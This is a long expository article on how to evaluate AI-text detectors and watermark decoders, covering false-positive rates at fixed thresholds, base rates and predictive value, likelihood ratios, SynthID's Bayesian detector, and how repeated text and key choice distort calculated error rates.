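Counting "Mixed" as a detection lowers Pangram's miss rate from 10.1% to 6.1%. The choice made no difference on human text, because neither detector called any of the 495 passages "Mixed". If Pangram had labeled ten of them "Mixed", an editor who investigates "Mixed" results would face a 2% false-positive rate and a 6.1% miss rate, while an editor who ignores them would face 0% and 10.1%. Epoch AI's rule, which counts "Mixed" as an error on both kinds of text, would give 2% and 10.1%, which describes neither editor. That rule is reasonable for grading whether verdicts are correct, but a comparison at a fixed false-positive rate has to count "Mixed" as flagged for both kinds of text or for neither.

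The problem is worse when texts mix human and AI writing, because testers must then decide how much AI involvement makes a text "AI". *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) compared several definitions of AI text and found that even Pangram, whose makers trained it to avoid false positives, had a high false-positive rate under some of them.

### What carries over between users

The best argument for fixed-rate comparisons is that a detector's error rates can be reported separately from the base rate, which depends on the user. Carlini and colleagues prefer detection and false-positive rates for this reason, since testers often don't know how common their target is. A publisher may expect 2% of its submissions to come from an AI, and a school may expect 30%. Both can use Bayes' rule to combine the same two rates from one test with their own base rate. Neither can rely on an accuracy figure from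 a test split evenly between AI and human text, because that figure reflects a 50% base rate.

A detection rate measured at a fixed false-positive rate is also harder to inflate than accuracy. The vendor of the detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate could raise its advertised accuracy from 89.5% to 98.8% just by testing it on a collection that is 99% human. Both rates would stay the same as long as the kinds of human and AI text did not change.

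That proviso limits the argument. Jabarian and Imas found that OriginalityAI flagged about 0.25% of novel excerpts at its best threshold for that genre, while Epoch AI found that it flagged 10% of published short fiction at its default setting. The texts and thresholds differed, and the company may have changed the tool between tests. A school that had relied on the first figure would still have seen far more texts flagged than it expected.

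### Whether 1% is low enough

Critics can fairly object that a 1% false-positive rate is only a convention. A university that checks 50,000 human-written essays a year at that rate would flag 500 of them. Researchers also disagree on which rate to use. Dugan and colleagues used 5%, while Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) used 0.1% in *NormDetect* because they had large web platforms in mind.

This objection applies only to the particular rate chosen, since the method works at any rate. Carlini and colleagues mention rates as low as 0.001%, and they ask researchers to publish the whole curve on a logarithmic scale, which gives the range from 0.01% to 0.1% as much space as the range from 10% to 100%. Readers can then look up the rate they need. The practical limit is the supply of human text. A tester needs 100,000 human passages for a single false positive to correspond to a rate of 0.001%. Even Epoch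 AI's result for Pangram, 0 false positives out of 495, is compatible with a true rate of about half a percent.

*Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) proposes weighting the area under the curve towards low false-positive rates, with the weight halving every five percentage points. This improves on the ordinary area, but half of the total weight still falls on false-positive rates above 5%, and only about 13% falls below 1%. A detector could score well and still be unusable for a school that caps false positives at 0.5%. Reporting results at a few fixed false-positive rates, or showing the full curve, seems more useful.

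### Whether the threshold keeps its rate

The more serious objection is that testers can set the threshold using the same human texts they test on. Perrone and Romano, for example, computed detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate separately for news, stories and general web text, setting each threshold on the 600 human texts of that kind in the test. The false-positive rate on those texts is therefore 1% by construction. A school has to choose its threshold before it sees next term's essays, and the rate on those may be quite different.

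*Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) measured how far false-positive rates drift from their target on peer reviews from two AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. It set thresholds for a 1% rate on a sample of ICLR reviews, then applied them to other reviews. Binoculars flagged 2.2% of the human reviews from ICLR and 0.9% of those from NeurIPS. The rate for GLTR, an older method, ranged from 1.4% to 10.6%. At a target of 0.1%, the drift for Binoculars was proportionally larger, with actual rates of 0.8% on ICLR and 0.3% on NeurIPS.

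Binoculars' developers published a false-positive rate of 0.01%. When Mozilla ran the tool on a different public collection, the rate was about 0.7%, or about 70 times as high. The lead developer suggested that text length might be partly responsible, so Mozilla cut every passage to the length he recommended. The rate fell to 0.4%, still 40 times the published figure.

Defenders of fixed rates reply that a good test should include this drift. The tester sets the threshold on one group of human texts, then counts errors on another group without changing it. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) sets the threshold by ranking the first group's scores. With 1,000 human texts and a 1% target, the threshold is the eleventh-highest score. The detector flags only texts that score above it, so at most ten of the 1,000 can be false positives. The paper then reports the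 false-positive rate achieved on the test texts alongside the target.

A threshold set on one group of human texts can work well on another when the two groups are similar. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested detectors on Kazakh passages from before ChatGPT. Two classifiers he trained on Kazakh text separated human from machine text almost perfectly, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.998, but at the default threshold they flagged 7.6% and 9.9% of the human test passages. For other detectors, which needed no training, he set each threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on human passages. On unseen human passages about different topics, their rates were between 0.6% and 1.4%. A small calibration set makes the true rate less certain. Ozaman estimates that a threshold set to give a 1% rate on only 391 passages could have a true rate anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%.

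Cui and colleagues set one threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate on 3,000 human documents, then counted errors on 7,521 others from eight sources, including news, recipes and Reddit posts. Their own detector flagged 8 of the 7,521, almost exactly the target rate. It caught 55.5% of 600 AI texts from the RAID benchmark, most of which Dugan and colleagues had altered to make them harder to detect. Cui and colleagues also required the upper confidence limit on the false-positive rate to be at most 1% for every source. A rival classifier caught 83% of the AI texts and flagged 7 human documents, but it failed this requirement with a limit of 1.2%. That limit is what two false positives among the 521 reviews would produce, and with one fewer the classifier would have passed.

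## The case for reporting how many flags are wrong

A developer can report the same detection and false-positive rates to every customer, but predictive value varies with each customer's base rate. Some researchers still think developers should report how many flags are likely to be wrong, because people act on that figure.

### From error rates to predictive value

Write π for the base rate, t for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. Of all the texts checked, a share πt are both marked and flagged, and a share (1−π)f are unmarked but flagged anyway. The predictive value is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

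predictive value = πt / (πt + (1−π)f)

This is Bayes' rule applied to a flag. It is easier to use with odds, meaning the ratio of marked to unmarked texts. Dividing the first share by the second gives

odds after a flag = odds before it × t/f

where the odds before the flag are π/(1−π). The factor t/f is the likelihood ratio of a flag, or how many times more probable a flag is for marked text than for unmarked text. In the earlier example of a million texts, t was 80% and f was 1%, so the ratio is 80. A flag there raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 80 to 99, which matches the predictive value of about 45% found by counting.

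The table repeats this for other base rates. The odds are for the 1% false-positive rate, and the last column is for a false-positive rate of one in a million, with the decoder still catching 80% of marked texts.

| Base rate | Odds before a flag | Odds after a flag | Predictive value, f = 1% | Predictive value, f = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 80 to 1 | 98.8% | over 99.99% |
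| 10% | 1 to 9 | 80 to 9 | 89.9% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 80 to 99 | 44.7% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 80 to 999 | 7.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 80 to 9,999 | 0.8% | 98.8% |

A flag is as likely to be right as wrong when the prior odds equal f/t, which here is 1 to 80, or a base rate of about 1.2%. As a rule of thumb, flags are mostly right only when the base rate is well above f/t. The base rate has to be about 10% for nine flags in ten to be right, and about 55% for 99 in 100.

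The false-positive rate usually matters more than the detection rate. Catching every marked text would raise the likelihood ratio only from 80 to 100, whereas a stricter threshold can raise it far more, even if it misses most marked texts. In the earlier illustration with 200-token passages, a one-in-a-million threshold cut the detection rate to 6%, but the likelihood ratio would still be 60,000. At a base rate of 0.1%, about 98% of the flags would be right.

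The same arithmetic works for texts that the decoder doesn't flag, using a likelihood ratio of (1−t)/(1−f), or about 0.2 in this example. At a base rate of 1%, only 0.2% of unflagged texts carry the mark, but at a base rate of 50% about 17% do. A higher base rate therefore makes a flag more reliable but its absence less reliable.

### An argument from computer security

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) made the same argument about software that raises an alarm when someone breaks into a computer system. Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. Even if the software caught every break-in and raised a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. If it caught 70% of break-ins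 with the same false-alarm rate, 42% of its alarms would be false.

At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the same installation would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson expected a security officer to stop paying attention well before that point, probably when about half the alarms were false. The evidence came from places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run experiments on this in computer security. Axelsson concluded that one should judge false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, not against the number of harmless events.

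In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) applies the argument to a hypothetical detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-written, the detector flags 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so about 16% of its flags are right. If half of the essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are right.

Few schools have a base rate as low as Axelsson's. If 30% of essays carry the watermark, a decoder with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% has a predictive value of 97%, and the teacher's main worry should probably be something other than chance false positives. But a watermark decoder tests for one company's key, so its base rate can be much lower than the share of essays written with AI. If AI wrote 30% of the essays but only a tenth of those came from the company whose decoder the school uses, the base rate is 3% and the predictive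 value falls to 71%. A school that used its estimate of all AI use as the base rate would expect 3% of the flags to be wrong, when the true share is 29%.

### Misreading a p-value

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the text is unmarked, so a p-value of 0.001 does not mean there is a 99.9% chance that the text is marked. If no student used the AI system, about one essay in 1,000 would still have a p-value of 0.001 or lower, and the chance that such an essay was marked would be zero.

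*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper about how generative AI produces false positives in science, describes the same error as a transposed conditional. Lawyers know it as the prosecutor's fallacy, in which someone concludes that the defendant is probably guilty because the evidence would be improbable if the defendant were innocent. Even when that probability is tiny, guilt can still be in doubt if many innocent people could have matched the evidence.

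The calculation of a p-value also leaves out how marked text scores, so the same p-value can be strong evidence in a short passage and none in a long one. The bell-curve illustration from earlier can show this. Let unmarked scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let marked scores have the same spread around a higher mean μ. A score of exactly z is then

exp(μz − μ²/2)

times more probable for marked text than for unmarked text. At 200 tokens, μ is 3.17, the value at which the decoder catches 80% of marked passages at a 1% false-positive rate. It grows with the square root of the length. The table gives the likelihood ratio for a text with exactly the p-value shown.

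| P-value of the text | 200 tokens | 400 tokens | 800 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 118 | 45 | 0.6 |
| One in a million | 23,000 | 78,000 | 23,000 |

At 200 tokens and a base rate of 1%, a text with a p-value of 0.001 has about a 54% chance of being marked. At 800 tokens, the same p-value is slightly more typical of unmarked text. Only one unmarked text in 1,000 scores that high, but a marked text of that length would average more than six standard deviations above chance, so it would rarely score as low as three.

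The table also shows why a predictive value can mislead about a particular text. A flag at the 1% threshold has a likelihood ratio of 80 on average, because many flagged texts score far above the threshold. A 200-token text that barely crosses it has a likelihood ratio of about 10. At a base rate of 1%, 45% of the decoder's flags are right, but a flag on that borderline text has only about a 10% chance of being right. The score would be more useful than the flag to the teacher in that case.

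All of this assumes that a marked text carries the mark evenly throughout. A long human document with a few marked paragraphs could easily have a p-value of 0.001. Sander and colleagues inserted 400 marked tokens into unmarked Wikipedia text and found that a test of the whole document no longer reached a p-value of 0.01 once the document was longer than about 4,000 tokens. So the 0.6 in the table is evidence against the claim that Claude, say, wrote all 800 tokens, but it doesn't show that Claude wrote none of them. Anyone who computes a likelihood ratio has to decide which claim they are testing.

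### A range of base rates or a likelihood ratio

A developer who accepts the argument can act on it in two ways. The first is to publish the predictive value for a range of base rates, as in the first table. A school can then look up the row closest to its own situation without doing any arithmetic, although it still has to estimate its base rate. However, a marketing department might quote only the top row. "98.8% of flags are correct" is true of the decoder in the table at a base rate of 50%, but for a customer whose base rate is 0.1%, 93% of flags would be wrong.

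The other option is to report the likelihood ratio and leave the base rate to the user. Forensic scientists often present DNA evidence this way. They report how many times more probable the result is if the suspect left the sample than if someone else did, and the court weighs that against the other evidence. A decoder's developer could report that a score is 118 times more probable for a fully marked passage of that length than for an unmarked one.

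A likelihood ratio has an advantage in individual cases, because the odds before the flag don't have to come from the base rate of the whole class. A teacher can start from lower odds if the student can show dated drafts of the essay, or from higher odds if the student has admitted to using a chatbot on the previous assignment. The likelihood ratio stays the same unless the other evidence changes how the text would be likely to score, as evidence of heavy editing would.

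Schnell also treats the likelihood ratio as the proper measure of evidence, but warns that no finite ratio amounts to certainty. To be certain that an AI wrote an essay, one would have to assume that a human could not have written it, which Schnell calls "an audacious claim" for ordinary prose. The same limit applies to watermarks, because a person could by chance write any sequence of words that scores well against the key, however small the chance.

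Watermark decoders seem better suited to likelihood ratios than style-based detectors. To compute the ratio, a developer needs to know how often unmarked text gets a given score and how often marked text does. A decoder's developer can calculate the first frequency, but the maker of a style-based detector has to measure it on human texts. Schnell points out that there is no single distribution of human writing, since a mathematician proving a lemma, a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language all write differently. A style-based detector's likelihood ratio for an essay therefore depends on whose writing the developer compares it with.

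For both kinds of tool, how often marked text gets a given score is harder to estimate, because it depends on the model, the length, the subject and any later editing. A decoder's developer would need to publish separate figures for, say, short emails and long essays. A developer who hasn't measured these frequencies can still publish a p-value, which is probably one reason p-values are popular.

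People can misread likelihood ratios too. A dean who hears "118 times more probable" may think the odds are 118 to 1 that the student used AI, which is the prosecutor's fallacy again. The best report would probably give the likelihood ratio and the predictive value at three or four base rates, so the dean can see how much the conclusion depends on the base rate.

Neither format can correct a wrong false-positive rate. *Phantom Evidence* shows that overestimating the strength of a piece of evidence by a given factor causes the same error in the final log odds at every base rate. Suppose a developer calculates a false-positive rate of one in a million, but the true rate is one in 10,000. The odds that a flag is correct are then 100 times lower than the developer would calculate. At a base rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 80%, one flag in nine is wrong instead of one in 800.

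### The Bayesian detector for SynthID-Text

The published detector for SynthID-Text, the method used to watermark Gemini and Claude text, accounts for the base rate in its output, a number between 0 and 1. Hugging Face's documentation page *Utilities for Generation* defines this number as the probability that the text is watermarked, given the 0s and 1s that the decoder has recomputed from the key.

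Omidi and colleagues describe how a decoder calculates the probability that a text is marked. In unmarked text, every 0 and 1 is equally likely. In marked text, the probability of a 1 in a given round of the tournament is (3 − C)/4, where C is the chance that two words drawn for that round are the same. If C is 1, the words are always the same, so the round has no effect and a 1 still comes up half the time. If C is 0.5, a 1 comes up five times in eight, so each 1 multiplies the odds that the text is marked by 1.25 and each 0 multiplies them by 0.75. The decoder doesn't have access to the model's probabilities, so it learns how C tends to behave from training examples. It multiplies these factors together to get a likelihood ratio, multiplies that by the odds of a marked text before the test, and converts the result into a probability.

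Those prior odds are the weak point because they may not fit the texts that a user checks. In Hugging Face's software, the assumed base rate is 50% unless someone changes it. Omidi and colleagues describe it as the share of marked texts in the training data. A score of 0.98 at an assumed base rate of 50% means odds of 49 to 1. If only 1% of the user's texts are marked, the correct odds are 49 to 99, and the probability is 33%. At 0.1%, it is about 5%. Anyone who knows the assumed base rate can easily make this correction, but a user who sees only "0.98" has no reason to make it.

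Sander and colleagues chose not to use the Bayesian detector in their comparison with TextSeal. Their main objection is that it offers no guaranteed false-positive rate. They write that there is no principled way to set a threshold so that, for example, at most one document in 10,000 leads to a false accusation, a guarantee they consider essential for legal or regulatory use. They also object that the detector depends on its training data, that its scores can't be used in the statistical corrections needed for testing many parts of a document, and that outsiders can't audit a learned classifier.

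The complaint about guarantees seems too strong. It applies to someone who reads 0.98 as a probability and flags everything above it, but a user can also treat the output simply as a score and choose the threshold separately. Omidi and colleagues, who were not responding to this criticism, derive a threshold for any chosen false-positive rate. In terms of log odds, the detector should flag a text when

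log likelihood ratio + log prior odds > log prior odds + E₀ + z*s₀

where E₀ and s₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the log likelihood ratio in unmarked text, and z* is the point on the normal curve for the chosen rate. The prior odds appear on both sides and cancel. A detector that assumes a base rate of 50% and one that assumes 1% will therefore flag exactly the same texts, provided each has the threshold that suits it.

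This formula relies on the bell curve, which can be inaccurate at very strict rates. A developer can use simulation instead, because the 0s and 1s of unmarked text should behave like coin flips whatever the detector has learned. To get Sander and colleagues' rate of one in 10,000, the developer could run 10 million simulated texts of the right length through the trained detector and set the threshold at the score that only 1,000 of them exceed. The resulting rate is as trustworthy as any other calculated rate for a watermark and fails under the same conditions, such as heavy repetition. The simulation also turns each score into a p-value, which partly answers the objection about statistical corrections.

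A better objection is that the detector depends on its training data. Sander and colleagues found that it got much worse on text unlike its training examples. Google DeepMind's *SynthID Text* (2024), the public code for the method, includes instructions to train a separate detector for each key, on text representative of what the system will produce. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* adds that if several models share a watermark, the training set must include examples from all of them. If the threshold is set by simulation, a badly trained detector shouldn't flag more unmarked texts than intended, but it will miss more marked ones. Its probabilities will also be wrong by an unknown amount, which correcting for the base rate can't fix.

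Sander and colleagues write that the Bayesian detector isn't open source, but this is at least partly mistaken, since Google DeepMind's public code includes both the detector and the program that trains it. Sander and colleagues may have meant the trained detector that Google runs with its own secret key, which outsiders can't inspect. They also report that they couldn't get comparable results from the published description, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on the detector in a dispute.

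The Bayesian score can catch more marked text, which is the reason to accept these difficulties. Later tournament rounds often have little left to choose between, so C is close to 1 and their 0s and 1s are almost pure noise. A plain average still gives those rounds full weight. Omidi and colleagues prove that if developers keep adding rounds, the average's detection rate eventually falls to the false-positive rate. They also prove that the Bayesian score's detection rate never falls, because a round with C equal to 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Huang and colleagues (2025), whose detector also uses Bayes' rule, report relative gains in accuracy of up to 50% on code and 70% on mathematics, where watermarks are weak. Sander and colleagues recover some of the advantage without training by giving later rounds less weight in an ordinary z-test.

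Much of the dispute would disappear if the software also displayed the likelihood ratio it computes before applying its assumed base rate. A teacher could then apply the school's own base rate, and a court could ask for the simulated p-value. Someone would still have to check, on texts like the ones in question, that scores with a stated likelihood ratio of 100 occur 100 times as often in marked text as in unmarked text.

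## Do calculated false-positive rates hold on real text?

Researchers can check a calculated false-positive rate by running a decoder on a large collection of unmarked text and counting the flags. Early watermark decoders did badly on this test, mainly because real text repeats itself. For decoders that correct for repetition, measured rates have matched the calculated ones down to about one in 10,000. There is much less published evidence for lower rates, or for the single key that a company uses.

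### The 2023 audit

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* reports that the first papers on text watermarks checked for false positives on only about 500 unmarked texts. That is far too few to test a strict threshold. At z = 4, the nominal rate is about 3 in 100,000, so the expected number of false positives in 500 texts is 0.016. Even if the true rate were ten times the nominal one, there would be an 85% chance of seeing none.

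*Three Bricks*, a paper from Inria, Imatag and Meta, used 100,000 passages of 256 tokens from Wikipedia in several languages. It scored every passage under ten keys, which gave a million results for each version of each watermark. It tested the green-list method with γ = 0.25 and Aaronson's Gumbel-max method, and varied the window, the number of preceding tokens that help determine each token's value.

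With the usual z-test, both methods flagged far more passages than their nominal rates implied. Longer windows narrowed the gap, but the researchers estimated that reliable p-values would require a window of well over eight tokens. A window that long makes the watermark fragile, because changing one word changes the value of every token whose window includes it.

Part of the excess came from using the normal curve. When the researchers replaced it with the exact binomial and Gamma distributions, the measured rates came closer to the nominal ones, especially at strict thresholds, but they were still too high because of repetition.

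### How repetition produces false positives

A repeated word sequence gets the same value every time, but the p-value calculation treats each occurrence as a new random draw. *Three Bricks* reports a p-value of 10⁻²¹ for an unwatermarked Wikipedia article about *Nesothrips*, a genus of insects. The article contains a bulleted list, which repeats the same line breaks and bullet marks. To get a p-value that low, a 256-token passage needs around 130 green tokens, compared with the 64 expected by chance. Independent draws would very rarely produce that many. But if one bullet sequence occurs 60 times, a single draw decides the color of all 60 tokens, and the chance that they are all green is one in four.

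Wang and Li (2026), in *ByteMark*, give a formula for the effect. Suppose a text has N tokens, and its distinct sequences occur A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on times. If the decoder counts every occurrence, the variance of z in unmarked text is

(A₁² + A₂² + A₃² + …) / N

whereas the ordinary test assumes it is 1. This is the quantity V from Zhao and colleagues' theorem, applied to sequences instead of single tokens.

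In a text of 200 tokens where 150 sequences occur once and ten occur five times each, the squares of the counts add up to 150 + 250 = 400. The variance of z is therefore 400/200 = 2, and its standard deviation is 1.41. A z of 2 is then 1.41 standard deviations above average, and the probability of exceeding it is about 8% instead of 2.3%. A z of 4 is 2.83 standard deviations above average, with a probability of about 0.23% instead of 0.003%. This repetition multiplies the false-positive rate by about 3.5 at a threshold of 2 and by more than 70 at a threshold of 4.

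The remedy is to count each distinct sequence only once, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues had suggested in their original paper. *Three Bricks* tests two versions of this rule. One skips a token if its window has already occurred in the text, and the other skips it only if the window and the token have occurred together. The paper favors the second version, which leaves more tokens to count and so detects more marked text. With this rule and the exact distributions, the measured rates matched the nominal ones, except that they remained slightly too high when the window was zero and a single green list applied to all text.

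Wang and Li note that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported the same discrepancy in 2024 and found that leaving out repeats reduced it. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025) gives a theoretical justification for discarding repeats, which developers had adopted as a rule of thumb.

Discarding repeated token sequences loses little information. Wang and Li compare their method with one that keeps every occurrence and corrects the variance instead. If the watermark raises the expected score of every distinct sequence equally, counting each sequence once gives at least as strong a signal, relative to the noise, as keeping them all. When the window is very short, so many sequences repeat that few are left to count. Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026), in *AutoMark*, point out that this can make marked text harder to detect.

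### Larger and more varied checks in 2026

Sander and colleagues tested their TextSeal watermark and competing watermarks on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens. Their decoders count each combination of window and token once. The measured false-positive rates closely followed the nominal ones down to about one in 10,000. The version of TextSeal that gives more weight to tokens with several plausible alternatives also kept to its nominal rate, which is useful evidence because that version relies on a Gamma approximation rather than an exact distribution.

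A false-positive rate of one in 10,000 should produce about 100 flags in a million passages, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. At one in a million, only one flag is expected, so a count of zero or three would prove little. A million passages are therefore enough to test the rate of one false accusation per 10,000 documents that Sander and colleagues used as their example of a legal standard, but not rates much lower than that.

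Wang and Li tested ByteMark on fewer texts but more kinds of text. ByteMark is a green-list watermark that scores bytes, the units in which computers store text, so that one decoder can check the output of models with different tokens. They ran it on 1,000 documents from each of three English collections (web pages, Wikipedia articles and long answers to questions) and on 1,500 web pages each in German and Chinese. They cut each document to 400 characters and scored it under five keys. The table gives the percentage of results above each threshold, first counting every occurrence of a sequence and then counting each distinct sequence once.

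| Unmarked text | z > 2, all counted | z > 2, repeats removed | z > 3, all counted | z > 3, repeats removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nominal rate | 2.28% | 2.28% | 0.135% | 0.135% |
| English web pages | 2.72% | 2.02% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Wikipedia | 2.44% | 2.16% | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| Long answers | 2.98% | 2.44% | 0.24% | 0.20% |
| German web pages | 3.95% | 2.11% | 0.63% | 0.08% |
| Chinese web pages | 5.11% | 1.89% | 1.31% | 0.08% |

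Without the correction, the decoder flagged Chinese text at more than twice the nominal rate at z > 2 and nearly ten times that rate at z > 3. At z > 4, the measured rate was 0.48%, about 150 times the nominal 0.003%. Removing repeats brought the rate at z > 2 to between 1.9% and 2.4% for every collection and left no flags at z > 4.

The Chinese text was probably affected most because a common Chinese character takes up three bytes, while an English letter takes up one. ByteMark's eight-byte window therefore covers eight English letters but fewer than three Chinese characters. 400 Chinese characters also contain about three times as many bytes as 400 English letters, so a sequence has more places to recur. A developer who had tested only the Wikipedia articles would have found rates of 2.44% and 0.04% without the correction and might have concluded that repetition didn't matter.

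The corrected figures for z > 3 are based on very few flags. For Chinese, 0.08% is 6 results out of 7,500, where the nominal rate predicts about 10. These counts agree well, but they are too small to show whether the true rate is 0.08% or 0.13%. At z > 4, a perfectly calibrated decoder would produce on average only about one flag in all 30,000 results, so finding none is weak evidence that the nominal rate is right.

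### How many texts a claim needs

If a decoder wrongly flags a share f of unmarked texts, the probability that it flags none of n independent unmarked texts is (1 − f)ⁿ. For small f this is close to e^(−fn), which falls to 5% when fn is almost exactly 3. A true rate above 3/n would therefore produce at least one flag more than 95% of the time. When a test produces no flags, statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate.

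| Rate to be supported | Independent texts needed, with no flags |
|---|---:|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

The 500 texts in the early papers could thus support a rate of 0.6% at best. If any texts are flagged, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n for one flag and 6.3/n for two.

These are minimum numbers. A decoder whose true rate is one in a million has only a 5% chance of processing three million texts without flagging any. If its true rate is a tenth of that, the chance is about 74%. To confirm a rate of one in a million to within about 20%, rather than just set an upper limit on it, a tester needs around 100 flags and so around 100 million texts.

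A small test can make a decoder's false-positive rate look higher or lower than it is. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) reports a test of two watermarks on 300 unmarked texts at a nominal rate of 1%. One decoder flagged six texts (2.0%) and the other flagged one (0.3%). The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.7% to 4.3% for the first and almost zero to 1.8% for the second. Both include 1%, so the test is not good evidence that either decoder misses its nominal rate.

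*TANGO* (2026), which describes a watermark for models that don't write strictly from left to right, reports such a test well. Its decoder flagged none of 500 ordinary web texts at z > 4, and the paper gives an upper limit of 0.74% instead of presenting the rate as zero. The limit is slightly above 3/500 because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end. This limit is still more than 200 times the nominal rate of 0.003%.

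The scores contain more information than the count of flags. In *TANGO*'s test they averaged −0.46, with a standard deviation of 1.08. If they followed a normal curve, the rate at z > 4 would be about 2 in 100,000, slightly lower than the nominal rate. This estimate is reasonable, but it depends on the shape of the tail, which 500 texts are too few to show. ByteMark's uncorrected scores on Chinese text had a standard deviation of 1.33. A normal curve with that spread would give a rate of 0.13% at z > 4, but the measured rate was nearly four times as high. A few very repetitive documents probably account for the difference, since they affect the tail far more than the overall spread.

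The same arithmetic applies to the claim in *Three Bricks* that its tests give "close-to-perfect control" of the false-positive rate even below one in a million. If the p-values are correct, about one in a million results should have a p-value that low. If a million independent results included none, the upper limit on the false-positive rate would still be three in a million. If we count only the 100,000 different passages, the limit rises to three in 100,000. The experiment can therefore test rates down to roughly one in 100,000, and the claim about lower rates rests on the mathematics.

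The claim may still be right, and the close match at looser thresholds supports the assumptions behind the calculation. But a match at loose thresholds isn't enough to confirm the rate at strict ones. The error for ByteMark's uncorrected decoder grew from a factor of two at z > 2 to a factor of 150 at z > 4.

### Why more keys are not more texts

Scoring 100,000 passages under ten keys takes less work than collecting a million passages. Each passage gets ten separate scores, one per key, which help to show how often a random key would flag it. But the extra keys add no information about passages outside the collection.

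Suppose one text in 100,000 is so unusual that the decoder flags it under every key. The false-positive rate is then at least one in 100,000. A random sample of 100,000 texts has a 37% chance of containing no such text, and testing the same texts under ten or a thousand keys doesn't change that. A sample of a million different texts would almost certainly contain at least one.

One text can also produce several flags. Of the uncorrected Chinese results, 0.48% were above z = 4. That is 36 flags, but each document was tested with five keys, so they could have come from as few as eight documents. Testers should therefore report the number of different texts and keys as well as the total number of results, and should group results by text when calculating confidence limits.

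Different texts may not be fully independent either. Wikipedia has many short articles written to the same pattern, and their shared phrases get the same values under a given key. If a decoder wrongly flags one article about a genus of insects, it's more likely to wrongly flag others like it.

### One key instead of an average over keys

Other guarantees also average over keys, as Zhao and colleagues' theorem does, although a company uses only one key. *Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calls its guarantee "key-randomized", and Wang and Li's theorem has the same form.

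Many people may send the same form letter without changing a word. A nominal rate of 1% means that the decoder would flag this letter under one key in 100. Once the company has chosen its key, the decoder flags the letter every time or never. If 1,000 different letters are in common use, the decoder will wrongly flag about ten of them, and will do so for everyone who sends them. Checking the letter again won't help, because the decoder will repeat the same calculation. Counting each sequence once doesn't help either, because that removes repeats within a text but not between texts.

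Gloaguen and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which a decoder uses its key to divide all tokens at random into 100 classes and flags any text whose last token falls in the first class. For any given text, exactly 1% of keys lead to a flag, which matches the calculated rate. But if the key puts the full stop in the first class, the decoder will flag most of what people write.

Real decoders combine many tokens, which weakens the effect but doesn't eliminate it. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) warn in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* that removing repeats may not be enough to make p-values valid, because natural language favors certain word sequences and a particular key may happen to score those sequences highly.

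The false-positive rate under a single key can differ greatly from the average over keys. Suppose that, averaged over keys, the scores of unmarked texts follow the normal curve exactly, and that a quarter of their variance comes from common phrases that all the texts share. Under any one key, those phrases shift every score by the same amount.

| Key | Actual rate when the nominal rate is 1% | Actual rate when it is one in a million |
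|---|---:|---:|
| Typical key | 0.4% | 0.02 in a million |
| Worst sixth of keys, at least | 1.7% | 0.5 in a million |
| Worst 1 in 44 keys, at least | 6.3% | 7 in a million |

The average rate over all keys is exactly 1% in the middle column and one in a million in the last. Most keys have a lower rate than the average, and a few have a much higher one. A company that tested ten keys and published the average could easily deploy a key with several times the published rate.

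This may also explain the small excess that *Three Bricks* found with a window of zero. In that setting, each key has only one green list for all text, so the million results depend heavily on which ten lists happened to be drawn.

### Checking and correcting for the key

A developer can measure the rate for each key separately. *DenMark* (2026) did this for 100 keys and two language models, at a nominal rate of 1%. The average rates were 0.61% and 0.63%, and the worst keys had rates of 0.96% and 0.98%, so no key exceeded 1%. This is more reassuring than an average alone, but by the 3/n rule, up to 3% of all keys could still exceed 1%.

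A company can test the specific key it will use, so it doesn't need to know how all keys behave. Fernandez and colleagues tried 50 candidate keys for each configuration and kept the one whose p-values on unmarked text were closest to an even spread between 0 and 1. They then compared the chosen keys' nominal and measured rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents, which averaged 715 tokens. This large follow-up test matters because they selected keys by the biggest gap anywhere in the distribution, and a serious error at a low rate produces only a small gap. If a key's rate were 0.1% where the nominal rate is 0.01%, the gap would be only 0.09 percentage points, and the selection would probably miss it. A good result on Wikipedia doesn't guarantee a good result on form letters, which have their own common phrases.

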